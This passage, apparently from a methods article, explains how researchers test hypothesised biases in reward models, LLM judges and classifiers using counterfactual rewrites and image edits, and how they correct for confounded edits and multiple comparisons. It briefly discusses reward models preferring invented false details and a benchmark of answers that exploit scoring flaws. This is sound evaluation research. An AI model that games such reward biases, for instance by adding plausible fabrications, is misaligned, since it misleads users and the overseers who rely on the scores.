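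The researchers suspected that the reward model liked invented details in general. Before they saw the final test results, they wrote a broader hypothesis themselves and asked the rewriters to add specific false details that were not obviously wrong. The added details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. For a single pair, that difference corresponds to a 93% chance that people would prefer the answer with the invented details. The judge preferred the answer with the invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

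Wang and colleagues warn that a description that passes the test may be a special case of a broader bias, or may name something that only correlates with the real cause. They recommend reading the pairs by hand. Several of their published examples support this advice. In these, the original answer is little more than "I can't help with this", and the rewriter adds a sentence about how people get caught or a suggestion to see a mental health professional. A reward model that scored almost any longer reply higher than a bare refusal would reward all of these changes. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether the content mattered.

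### Would the search miss a real bias?

Wang and colleagues compared their search with simpler versions that tested the same number of features. Five rounds with four variations per candidate found the strongest and most varied set of biases. Three rounds with eight variations came next, and a single round (best-of-N search) came last. This order makes sense if later rounds can build on earlier results, as they did with the triple spaces. But the evidence is weak, because they ran each version only once and got usable results in only six topics.

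They also planted known preferences to see whether the language model would propose them. They gave a bonus to answers that started with a word like "Sure", used headings or contained lists, and added random noise to the rewards. The language model proposed relevant features even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But Wang and colleagues point out that the model may also propose features that don't distinguish high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. For example, it might suggest lists because they are easy to notice.

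The success rate depended heavily on how common the feature was in the sampled answers, and was highest when a good share of answers had the feature and a good share did not. The estimates come from only ten runs each and cover only the first step of the search, but they suggest that finding a rare bias will usually take some luck, such as a typing error that leads to a hypothesis about spaces.

### Adding a feature to one answer and removing it from another

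Wang and colleagues mostly add features, but *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each claim in both directions. Given two answers to the same prompt, a language model proposes features that might explain why one has the higher reward. A rewriter adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The claim passes if the lower reward rises and the higher reward falls.

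Two of their examples show what can count as a pass:

| Prompt | Claimed feature | Reward after adding it | Reward after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why can cattle fly?" | Answers directly before giving context | 0.30 → 3.03 | 7.06 → 5.75 |
| "Why are waves always on land?" | Asks which type of wave the user means | −4.16 → −1.69 | 4.63 → 4.31 |

The lower-scoring answer about cattle was confused and suggested that they have wings. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, which made the answer more direct but also more clearly correct. The removal is a better test here, because the edited answer still explains that cattle cannot fly, only later. It changed the reward about half as much. In the wave example, removing the feature lowered the reward by only 0.31, but this counts as a success because success depends only on the direction of the change.

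Even when a claim is tested in both directions, a good rewriter may accidentally improve a bad answer and damage a good one, and both changes would count as support for the claim. The researchers could measure this by having the same rewriter make an irrelevant change to each answer and counting how often the rewards still move as predicted.

Even so, most plausible explanations failed. GPT-4o read the two answers and proposed features, of which 35% to 38% passed in both directions, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to write explanations, using features that had passed as good examples and features that had failed as bad ones. On 300 new pairs of answers, the best of these models had pass rates of 41% to 48%. The evaluation used a different rewriter from the one used in training, so these rates did not come simply from exploiting quirks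 of the training rewriter.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. They identified six suspicious preferences, such as for padded or more expert-sounding answers, and added these features to the worse answers in a training set. They trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answers. For one model, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking, where answers exploit flaws in the scoring, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting these preferences accounts for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

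### Judges and questions with a right answer

The two-way test does not show whether a preference is a mistake, and a preference for direct answers probably isn't one. Wang and colleagues use a second model to decide. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions with a known answer. It tests language models that judge which of two answers is better. The test set, JudgeBench, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on problems in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

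Suppose the hypothesis is that a judge overvalues new or unusual information. A larger language model rewrites each incorrect answer so that the answer includes such information but remains incorrect. The correct answer stays the same. The hypothesis passes if the judge makes more errors than it did with the original answers.

The hypotheses come from the judge's mistakes. Lai and colleagues start by using seven known biases to rewrite incorrect answers in another dataset. When the judge picks an incorrect answer, they ask it to explain its choice and then elaborate on its reasoning. The larger model uses these explanations to name possible new biases. The researchers add the ones that pass to the list, then use the longer list to provoke new mistakes in the next round.

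Between 14 and 48 biases were found in each of seven judges. Adding a feature that a judge was confirmed to favour to the incorrect answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

The number of confirmed biases is weak evidence because any increase in errors counts as confirmation. Rewriting an answer can change a judge's choice for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so a hypothesis with no real effect would pass about half the time. The judge with 48 confirmed biases, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had an error rate of 48.6% before the answers were rewritten, so it was close to guessing. The average increase is also somewhat too high, because it includes only the hypotheses that passed and is measured on the same questions used to confirm them.

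JudgeBench-Pro, a harder test, provides better evidence that some of the biases are real and affect other models. Lai and colleagues built it using ten biases from Qwen2.5-1.5B and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4o chose the incorrect answer in 74.7% of cases, while the best of the five models they tested did so in 20.4%. They kept only examples where another model, Qwen3-32B, chose incorrectly whichever answer came first, so the high error rates show that the same rewritten answers can mislead several models, but not how often this would happen with ordinary answers.

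Rewriting also made the answers longer, and judges often prefer long answers. On a more general dataset, the rewritten answers raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut them back to roughly their original length, the error rate was 27.9%. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 3-point increase as evidence that the biases do more than add length. They may be right, but shortening the answers removed 18.5 of the 21.5 points. That reduction cannot all be attributed to length, because cutting off the end of an answer may also remove the feature that the rewriter added.

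## What if the generated input changes more than the claim names?

In the boat example, water has no effect on the classifier, and a perfect editor would confirm this. Suppose instead that removing the water from the 100 photos that show it also deletes the hull in 18 of them, and that adding water to the 100 dry photos also inserts a boat in 15. The label changes in all 33 cases, always in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The measured causal concept effect (CaCE) is

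$$\frac{18+15}{200}=0.165$$

although the true effect is zero. For comparison, Zablocki and colleagues measured an effect of about 11% for glasses in their face classifier and treated it as a probable bias. A tester who saw 16.5% would probably conclude that the boat classifier relies on water.

More photos would not help. Thirty-three changes in one direction and none in the other would already pass any ordinary significance test, and editing 2,000 photos in the same way would give about 330 changes and the same 0.165.

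The mistakes add up because they have a common cause. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) points out that an ordinary image generator samples from the distribution of the observed data, so it does not account for the effects of an intervention. In the boat collection, 90% of the photos with water show a hull. A generator that has learned this tends to draw a hull when it draws water.

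Damage unrelated to water can also produce a false effect. Suppose the editor destroys a fifth of all hulls, whether it is adding or removing water. It then destroys 18 of the 90 hulls in the wet photos when it removes water, and 2 of the 10 hulls in the dry photos when it adds water. Those 2 count against the hypothesis, because the "boat" label disappears as the water appears, so the measured effect is (18 − 2)/200 = 0.08. If half the photos in each group had shown a hull, the editor would have destroyed 10 hulls in each group and the errors would have cancelled. General damage is therefore most misleading when the real cause is more common in one group than in the other.

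### What goes wrong in an edit

Sometimes the rewritten text lacks the feature it was meant to have. Wang and colleagues checked how often their rewritten answers had the intended feature. The rate was at least 91.8% for 16 of their 17 candidate features. The other feature was presenting TikTok ideas in long paragraphs, which 77.3% of the rewritten answers did, compared with 29.7% of the originals. Because rewriting raised the share by only 47.6 percentage points, the measured effect is probably about half the real one. This fault can make a true hypothesis fail the test, but it can't make a false one pass unless something else changes too.

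Correlated features are more dangerous. In the hiring task of Arcuschin and colleagues, one pair was meant to vary the prestige of a candidate's school. The rewriter gave one version a Bachelor of Science from Harvard and the other an associate degree, a shorter qualification, from a community college, so the level of degree differed too. To make a candidate seem older, the rewriter added jobs going back twenty years, which also added experience. To vary seniority, it turned one version into an executive vice president and the other into a junior IT analyst.

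An edit can also damage the object it should leave alone. For example, removing the water around a boat can also remove its hull. In Penzel's cat-and-dog example, an image-editing model handled changes to the animals' fur but produced "various failure cases" when it changed the background. Penzel suspects that such edits were uncommon in the model's training data, and instead changed the background by calculation, scaling the pixels near the edges of the image. This method can't accidentally redraw a dog's ears, but it can only change simple properties such as brightness, and it works best if the animal is in the middle.

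Unintended changes can build up if a test edits the same picture several times. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* describes a procedure that applies each edit to the result of the previous one. Suppose a model identifies someone as a doctor and cites the stethoscope and the white coat. The test removes the stethoscope, then removes the coat from the edited picture. If the answer changes only at the second step, the coat may have been decisive, the model may have needed at least one of the two, or the picture may have become too strange. If each edit leaves the rest of the picture intact 90% of the time, the rest will be intact in only 81% of pictures after two edits.

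The input as a whole may also look artificial, even if each part is fine. In the loan example, the rewriter gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia, a combination that Arcuschin and colleagues call unlikely. Claude could have reacted to that mismatch. An image editor that redraws the whole picture may change its texture everywhere, so the test would partly compare a photograph with a generated image.

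Unintended changes in length, fluency and tone are particularly common in text. Arcuschin and colleagues examined 40 pairs of résumés that were supposed to differ in length. On average, the longer versions were 4.9% longer than the originals and the shorter ones were 34.9% shorter. The rewriter also added 58 lines of measurable achievements, such as cutting downtime by 30%, and removed 18 such lines and three jobs. A model that preferred the longer résumés might therefore be responding to stronger qualifications rather than length.

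Even a trivial instruction can cause unintended changes. In *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to change whether a film review started with a vowel, but it also corrected spelling mistakes. It also had trouble with answers phrased as questions. Asked to make "Can you clarify what you mean by 'task rabbit'?" more positive, it replaced the question with an explanation of the service.

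Finally, the model that checks the edits may make the same mistake as the model that made them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini both as one of their rewriters and to judge whether the rewritten answers had the feature. If it misunderstood a feature, it could write the wrong thing and then approve it. We can't tell from the high rates above how often this happened. The same could happen with images if an editor painted a few white stripes and a vision-language model accepted them as a crosswalk.

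### Using a judge to reject bad edits

The usual remedy is to have another model check the pairs. For each concept, Arcuschin and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 up to 100 pairs and asked it to rate how well each pair isolated the concept, from 1 ("not a valid counterfactual") to 5 ("clean isolation"). They kept a concept only if at least 75% of its pairs received a 4 or 5.

This removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%. The rate was 65% for hiring, 27% for university admissions and 20% for loans. Concepts that a single phrase or number can express did very well. All the sampled pairs passed for pronouns after a candidate's name, a sentence about willingness to relocate, and an applicant's income. Concepts that involve the whole document did badly:

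| Concept | Pairs rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the school | 55% |
| Wordiness of the résumé | 48% |
| Length of the résumé, second version | 28% |
| Length of the résumé, first version | 10% |
| Age | 0% |
| Seniority | 0% |

A concept that fails this check is untested, not necessarily false. The models may well favour long résumés for their length alone, but these edits can't distinguish that from a preference for more information.

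A concept can also pass when confounding explains its measured effect. The rule allows up to a quarter of a concept's pairs to be confounded. If 15% of those confounded pairs changed the decision in the same direction, they would by themselves produce an effect of 3.75 percentage points, about the size of Claude's preference for minority religions. The religion edit is a single sentence, so it is probably much less confounded than the rule allows, but passing the rule isn't enough to exclude confounding as the cause of that preference.

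The judge also rates each pair separately. A rating of 4 allows small changes of wording that are unlikely to affect the decision. But a slight change of tone repeated in a thousand pairs might be enough to produce an effect as small as those in the hiring task, which were between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points.

To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand. Their ratings were within one point of the judge's in 80% of cases, with an average difference of 0.91. This is only a modest improvement on giving every pair a 3, which would have been within one point in 60% of cases, with an average difference of 1.2, because the sample contained equal numbers of pairs at each of the judge's five ratings. More reassuringly, the judge was usually stricter than the researcher, as most disagreements were over pairs that the researcher accepted and the judge marked down.

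An imperfect judge can still be useful. If it caught two thirds of the 33 faulty boat edits, 11 would remain among 178 pairs, and the false effect would fall from 16.5% to 6.2%. But if it tended to miss the kinds of faults the editor makes, the effect would hardly fall.

### Measuring what else changed

A tester can also measure other features before and after the edit. In the boat example, counting hulls would show that 18 had disappeared and 15 had appeared. But a tester who thought to count hulls would already have the right hypothesis. Routine measurements such as length, spelling and tone are still worth taking because they catch the most common faults.

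Wang and colleagues also used a check that needs no list. They showed a language model a random sample of pairs and asked it which feature the rewriter had changed. A second model compared each guess with the real instruction, and they essentially matched in the vast majority of cases. If the rewriter had also doubled the length of every answer, the first model would probably have mentioned it. However, a model that has to name one difference will name the most obvious one, and a less obvious difference can still affect the reward.

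GPT-5 mini also rated the pairs on a ten-point scale and gave nearly all of them a 9 or 10, but it had generated some of them itself.

### Different rewriters and edits that should do nothing

When a rewrite by one of Wang and colleagues' three language models gained a lot of reward, the other two models' rewrites tended to gain as well. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of a single model explains a result. But language models share many habits. If all three also corrected spelling mistakes, their results would agree just as well as if the named feature had caused the change in reward.

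An edit that should have no effect gives more direct evidence of what editing alone does. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on their 512 mixed prompts, and the reward model preferred only bold text. If rewriting alone had raised the reward substantially, the model would probably have preferred at least some of the other six features too.

An edit that should not affect the label can measure the general damage an editor does, but it misses changes that come with one particular feature. For the boat classifier, a tester could instruct the editor to make the sky slightly bluer and count how many "boat" labels disappear. This would reveal an editor that destroys a fifth of all hulls whatever edit it makes, but not one that inserts boats only when it draws water, because the test edit adds no water.

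### Using text in place of images

Another approach avoids editing pictures. It uses CLIP, which converts both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the embeddings of images and then gave it the embeddings of sentences.

One of their classifiers had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in its training photos were on water. To measure how much the ocean matters, the method compares sentences such as "A photo of a gull on the ocean" and "A photo of a gull". The ocean's effect is the average difference in the predicted probability of "waterbird". Because the method doesn't edit photos, it can't damage the bird while changing the background.

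This works only if the classifier treats a sentence like a matching picture. CLIP, however, puts images and texts in separate regions, and the difference between the embeddings of a picture and its caption is called the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues found that this gap is roughly constant and at right angles to the directions in which images differ from each other, so using it would not help a classifier tell images apart.

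Suppose a photo of a gull has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 1) and its caption has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0). The first two numbers describe the content, and the third is 1 for every image and 0 for every text. A classifier with the weights 2, −1 and 0 gives both a score of 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

In real embeddings, the gap between image and text varies. On a large collection of captioned photos, the gaps for single pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the overall gap, where 1 would mean the same direction. For class averages, it was 0.94. Text is therefore a better substitute for images when the tester averages over many examples than when the question is about one picture.

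Zhang and colleagues handle several attributes at once with the Shapley value, which averages an attribute's effect over different combinations of the others. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" is 0.5 for a plain sentence, 0.8 if it mentions the ocean, 0.7 if it mentions webbed feet, and 0.9 if it mentions both. Mentioning the ocean raises the probability by 0.3 in the plain sentence and by 0.2 in the one with webbed feet, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

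The method can't test a detector like YOLOv8, which doesn't take CLIP embeddings as input. It also shares FaithTrace's weakness, since CLIP's embedding of "on the ocean" may partly represent the boats and gulls that often appear in ocean photos.

The substitution is unnecessary if the classifier already reads text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes classifiers that see only a caption of each image. In a test on the 20 flower classes with the most mistakes, the researchers added the top-ranked concept for the correct class to each caption, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. The edited text is the classifier's real input, but adding an unrelated phrase would still be a useful comparison.

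### Rewriting twice

The checks so far are meant to find or avoid bad edits. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) leaves the unintended changes in and tries to cancel them out. It rewrites an answer, rewrites the result to reverse the intended change, and compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. If GPT-4o corrects the spelling in both rewrites, the spelling no longer differs between them.

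Let *R*(*y*) be the reward for an answer *y*, and let Re(*y*, 1) and Re(*y*, 0) be versions that a rewriter has produced with and without the feature. For an original answer that has the feature, the two estimates of its effect are

$$\text{single}=R(y)-R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{double}=R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1))-R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

When the original lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, and the double estimate is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

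To see when this works, split the reward into two parts. One part, *a*, depends on the feature and on things the rewriter never changes, such as the topic. The other part, *b*, depends on things it may change by accident, such as spelling. An original with the feature has the reward *a*₁ + *b*. The first rewrite has *a*₀ + *b*′, and the second has *a*₁ + *b*″. Subtracting gives

$$\text{single}=(a_1-a_0)+(b-b')$$

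$$\text{double}=(a_1-a_0)+(b''-b')$$

The true effect is *a*₁ − *a*₀. The single estimate adds to this the difference between the original author's writing and the rewriter's. The double estimate instead adds the difference between two pieces of the rewriter's writing, which averages to zero if both have the same accidental features on average.

Reber and colleagues therefore need two assumptions. The accidental features of a rewritten answer must not depend on whether the rewriter was adding or removing the named feature. The reward must also be the sum of a part due to the accidental features and a part due to everything else, with no interaction between them. Given these assumptions, bounded rewards and independently sampled answers, they prove that the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers would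 halve the error.

Suppose an answer has the feature and a reward of 2.0. The feature's true effect is to add 0.5 to the reward, and the rewriter's cleaner prose adds 0.8.

- Removing the feature gives 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The single estimate is 2.0 − 2.3 = −0.3, so a feature that the reward model likes seems to be one that it dislikes.
- Putting the feature back gives 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8. The double estimate is 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5, which is correct.

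The prose is already clean, so the second rewrite does not add another 0.8, and the method depends on this. If the second rewrite added 0.3 by improving the prose, the final answer would score 3.1 and the estimate would be 0.8.

### When the errors do not cancel

What happens to that extra 0.3 over a whole dataset depends on where it comes from. Take a matching answer without the feature, which has a reward of 1.5. Adding the feature gives 2.8, and removing it again gives 2.3. The table shows the estimates for both answers and their average:

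| Estimate | Original has the feature | Original lacks it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Double rewrite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Double, if every second pass adds 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Double, if adding the feature always brings an extra 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the single rewrite's two errors cancel because the dataset is balanced and rewriting improves both kinds of answer equally. They would not cancel if only the answers with the feature contained spelling mistakes. If rewriting raised the scores of those answers by 0.8 and left the others unchanged, the single estimates would be −0.3 and 0.5, averaging 0.1. The double estimate would still be 0.5 for both kinds of answer.

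In the third row, the improvement depends on how many times the rewriter has processed the text. This dependence distorts the result for each group but cancels out in a balanced average. A third rewrite would reveal it, since an answer should otherwise score about the same after the third pass as after the first.

The last row shows the serious failure. Something else changes whenever the rewriter adds the feature and changes back whenever the rewriter removes it, so more rewrites won't separate the effects of the two. This could happen with school prestige if the rewriter wrote "Bachelor's degree" every time it wrote "Harvard".

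One of Reber and colleagues' published examples seems to have this problem. The original answer lists what a degree in criminal justice can do for a student. To make the answer negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree is "unable" to do these things. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The double estimate attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the negative version also made a different factual claim.

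Double editing would help only partly with the boats. Suppose, as at the start of this section, that the editor deletes a fifth of the hulls whenever it removes water and inserts a boat into a sixth of the boatless photos whenever it adds water. Comparing each photo's first edit with its second would then give about 10 label changes among 200 photos, or 5%, instead of 16.5%. The effect shrinks because a hull that the first edit deletes is usually missing from both versions. It does not reach zero, because the remaining mistakes still depend on whether the editor is adding or removing water.

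The assumption that the two parts add can also fail. Suppose a friendly tone changes a reward model's score a lot for sloppy answers but hardly at all for polished ones. Both versions that RATE compares are polished, so it would find a small effect even if the effect on the original answers was large.

### Does it work when the answer is known?

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on features that should have no effect on a reward model's score. They took film reviews and added spelling mistakes only to those that started with a vowel. The mistakes should lower the score, but the first letter should not affect it. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to start with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and rewrote that version to switch the first letter back to the original kind.

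In one case, the misspelled original had a reward of −7.6, and both rewritten versions had −5.6. Comparing the original with a rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) correctly gives 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers misspelled a larger share of the words, and so did the simple comparison of original reviews with and without an initial vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

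This is a good demonstration, but it suits the method unusually well. GPT-4o corrects nearly all spelling mistakes whichever letter it has to produce, so the setup almost guarantees that the main assumption holds.

Their second test measured how a review's length affects a classifier that decides whether the review is positive. The researchers strengthened the correlation between length and positivity in a sample of about 9,000 reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The simple comparison then showed a large effect of length. The single and double rewrites both gave estimates near zero, although the single estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. The second rewrite mattered less in this test because the first did little harm.

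A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, a general reward model, while the researchers made helpful answers in the sample increasingly likely to be complex. The simple estimate rose with the correlation, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant. The true effect is unknown, so a constant estimate shows only that the correlation did not distort it. The estimate could still include an error that comes with every helpful rewrite, since that error would not change with the correlation.

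### What it changes for real reward models

On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects than the simple comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. The developers of one of the models had tried to reduce this preference. By RATE's estimate, they reduced it less than it first appeared, and may have made the model penalise complexity.

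Reber and colleagues give ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o rewrote to change their length. In the single comparison, between the original and its rewrite, the longer version scores higher for all eight answers, by 0.019 on average. In the double comparison, between that rewrite and a second one that reverses the change in length, the longer version scores higher for five, and the average difference over all eight is 0.002. One original, about the history of first-person shooter games, begins without a capital letter and scored 0.117. The longer version scored 0.155, and it still scored 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain seems to have come from tidier writing. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how large the error from a single rewrite can be.

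Length is also a feature for which RATE's main assumption is doubtful. A rewriter has to add material to make an answer longer and remove material to shorten it again. If the additions are useful, RATE counts their value as an effect of length, and if they are padding, the reward model may score the answer lower. The estimate therefore applies to the way GPT-4o lengthens and shortens answers. People who write longer answers may add different material, so RATE can estimate a small effect even if the reward model usually gives long answers higher scores.

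Some features do not suit rewriting. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, two passes of rewriting produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They read the rewritten texts to find such cases and use only datasets in which the feature makes sense for every text.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so a tester who already has a rewriter can usually afford to compare the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates. A large gap between them is evidence that the first rewrite changed more than the named feature. A small gap is weaker evidence that it changed only that feature, because both estimates include any change that always comes with the feature.

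## How much evidence should a verdict rest on?

A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so even a perfectly clean edit that has no effect will sometimes seem to have one. A language model can write so many hypotheses that at least one such error becomes very likely. If 40 false hypotheses each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

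Arcuschin and colleagues faced this problem on a larger scale in their study of hiring, loan and admissions decisions. They sorted the inputs for each task into ten groups of similar texts and showed three from each group to OpenAI's o3, which proposed 647 concepts across the three tasks. They removed duplicates and concepts with badly confounded edits, which left 321. For each of the seven target models, they also dropped the concepts that the model cited in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.

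This left 1,194 concept-model pairs. With a 5% threshold, about 60 would pass even if no concept had any effect. The researchers reported 52 biases, so their results are good evidence only if the threshold was much stricter than 5%.

### Counting flips in each direction

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the target model's two decisions differ. Let *n*₊ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the concept, and *n*₋ the number in which it accepts only the other version. The statistic is

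$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_+-n_-)^2}{n_++n_-}$$

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs and finds 60 flips one way and 30 the other. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If the concept had no effect, each of the 90 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The expected number in each direction would then be 45, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so 60 is 3.16 standard deviations above the mean. The statistic is the square of 3.16, which is 10, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is *p* ≈ 0.0016.

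This calculation is an approximation. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that this approximation and a variant called mid-*p* work better than the traditional exact test, which is too conservative.

The 910 pairs without a flip affect the size of the effect but not the strength of the evidence. If the same 90 flips came from 2,000 pairs, the effect would be half as large and *p* would stay the same. Adding 55 flips in each direction, for 115 one way and 85 the other in 1,000 pairs, leaves the effect at 0.03 but raises *p* to 0.034.

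Many flips would happen without any edit. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a measurement in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs when it received exactly the same prompt twice. If 9% of decisions changed after an edit, the edit could therefore have had almost no effect. McNemar's test avoids this mistake because it compares the number of flips in each direction.

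### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses. For 40 hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/40 = 0.00125. If all 40 are false, the chance that any of them passes is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 5%, even if some overlap.

The example above, with *p* ≈ 0.0016, narrowly fails this test. It would have passed with one more flip in the favoured direction, which would lower *p* to 0.00115. It would also have passed if the language model had proposed only 30 hypotheses instead of 40. The evidence for this hypothesis would be the same, but the best of 40 results is slightly more likely to look good by chance than the best of 30.

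Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 concepts on Gemma 2 9B using the loan task, so the corrected significance threshold was 0.00018. One edit presenting the applicant as female raised the approval rate by 2.2 percentage points (*p* = 0.003), and one presenting the applicant as African American raised it by 1.8 points (*p* = 0.002). Either result would have been significant if it had been the only hypothesis tested, but both missed the corrected threshold. The researchers report one significant concept from this test, a lower loan-to-income ratio, but its listed *p* of 0.001 also seems to miss the threshold they give.

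Their main findings pass the significance threshold by a wider margin. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, 84 concepts entered testing, so the threshold was about 0.0006. Religious affiliation had a *p* of less than one in a million. The researchers applied the correction separately to each model on each task, giving 21 sets of tests. If no concept had any effect, about one of the 21 sets would still produce a false bias on average, so chance can explain only a few of the 52 biases.

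### Stopping before the data run out

Every pair requires two answers from the target model, so testing a concept after the result is clear wastes queries. Arcuschin and colleagues started with about 200 pairs per concept, roughly doubled the number at each stage, and checked the results each time.

Checking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a pass. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, which comes from clinical trials, limits this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. The threshold at each stage is

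$$\alpha_s=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

Here *t* is the share of the inputs used so far, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The number *z* is how many standard deviations the final threshold requires, which is 3.23 for a threshold of 0.00125. If a tester with 1,000 pairs checks four times, the thresholds are:

| Pairs tested | Share of the total | *p* must be below |
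|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 0.0000000000005 |
| 400 | 40% | 0.0000003 |
| 800 | 80% | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.00125 |

A concept would need at least 53 flips, all in the same direction, to pass after 200 pairs. The four thresholds add up to about 0.0016, so the early checks raise the maximum chance of a false pass among 40 hypotheses from 5% to about 6%.

The researchers also stopped testing concepts that were very unlikely to reach significance, which statisticians call stopping for futility. Once a concept had produced at least 25 flips, they simulated the rest of the test many times, assuming that the effect stayed the same size. They dropped the concept if fewer than 1% of the simulations reached significance. In one case, listing a candidate's pronouns had lowered acceptance by 1.6 points (*p* = 0.059), but the simulations showed no realistic chance of a significant result. This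 rule can miss a real bias, but it can't add false positives because the dropped concepts still count towards the Bonferroni correction.

Together, the two rules cut the average number of pairs per concept by about 40%. The study cost roughly $5,000 instead of $7,500, or about $97 per reported bias.

### What the tests found

The 52 effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. The table shows some of them, with the 95% intervals that Arcuschin and colleagues published:

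| Task | Target model | Version the model favoured | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.8 |
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female | 5.1 | 2.8 to 7.3 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | 4.8 | 1.8 to 7.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 |
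| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish language ability | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.0 |
| Hiring | Gemma 3 12B | African-American names | 3.3 | −0.2 to 6.8 |
| Loans | GPT-4.1 | Female | 1.7 | −0.9 to 4.2 |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured a minority. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

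A model can also have no reported biases because it mentions its biases in its answers. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases on the admissions task, where its ordinary answers cited 69 of the 79 concepts. It sometimes inferred an applicant's race from their name and counted diversity in their favour.

### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Only 35 of the 52 intervals (67%) exclude zero. An interval that includes zero normally means the effect is not significant at the 5% level, but all 52 effects had passed a far stricter test.

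The explanation is probably how the researchers calculated the intervals. They used the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two acceptance rates as if they came from separate groups of applicants. Both rates actually come from the same applicants, so most differences between applicants cancel out.

The difference this makes is large. In the example with 60 and 30 flips, suppose the model accepts 53% of the versions with the concept and 50% of those without it. Two separate groups of 1,000 would give a margin of error of

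$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.53\times 0.47}{1000}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}=0.044$$

and an interval from −0.014 to 0.074. For pairs, the margin is

$$\frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{90-\frac{30^2}{1000}}=0.0185$$

and the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, which excludes zero.

The published results fit this explanation. QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish has an interval from 0.3 to 7.7 points, but its *p*-value is about 0.0000006. With 1,175 pairs and an effect of 4 points, that *p*-value implies roughly 68 flips one way and 21 the other, which would give a paired interval of about 2.4 to 5.6 points. The 67% figure therefore depends more on how the intervals were calculated than on the biases themselves.

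### Missed biases and exaggerated ones

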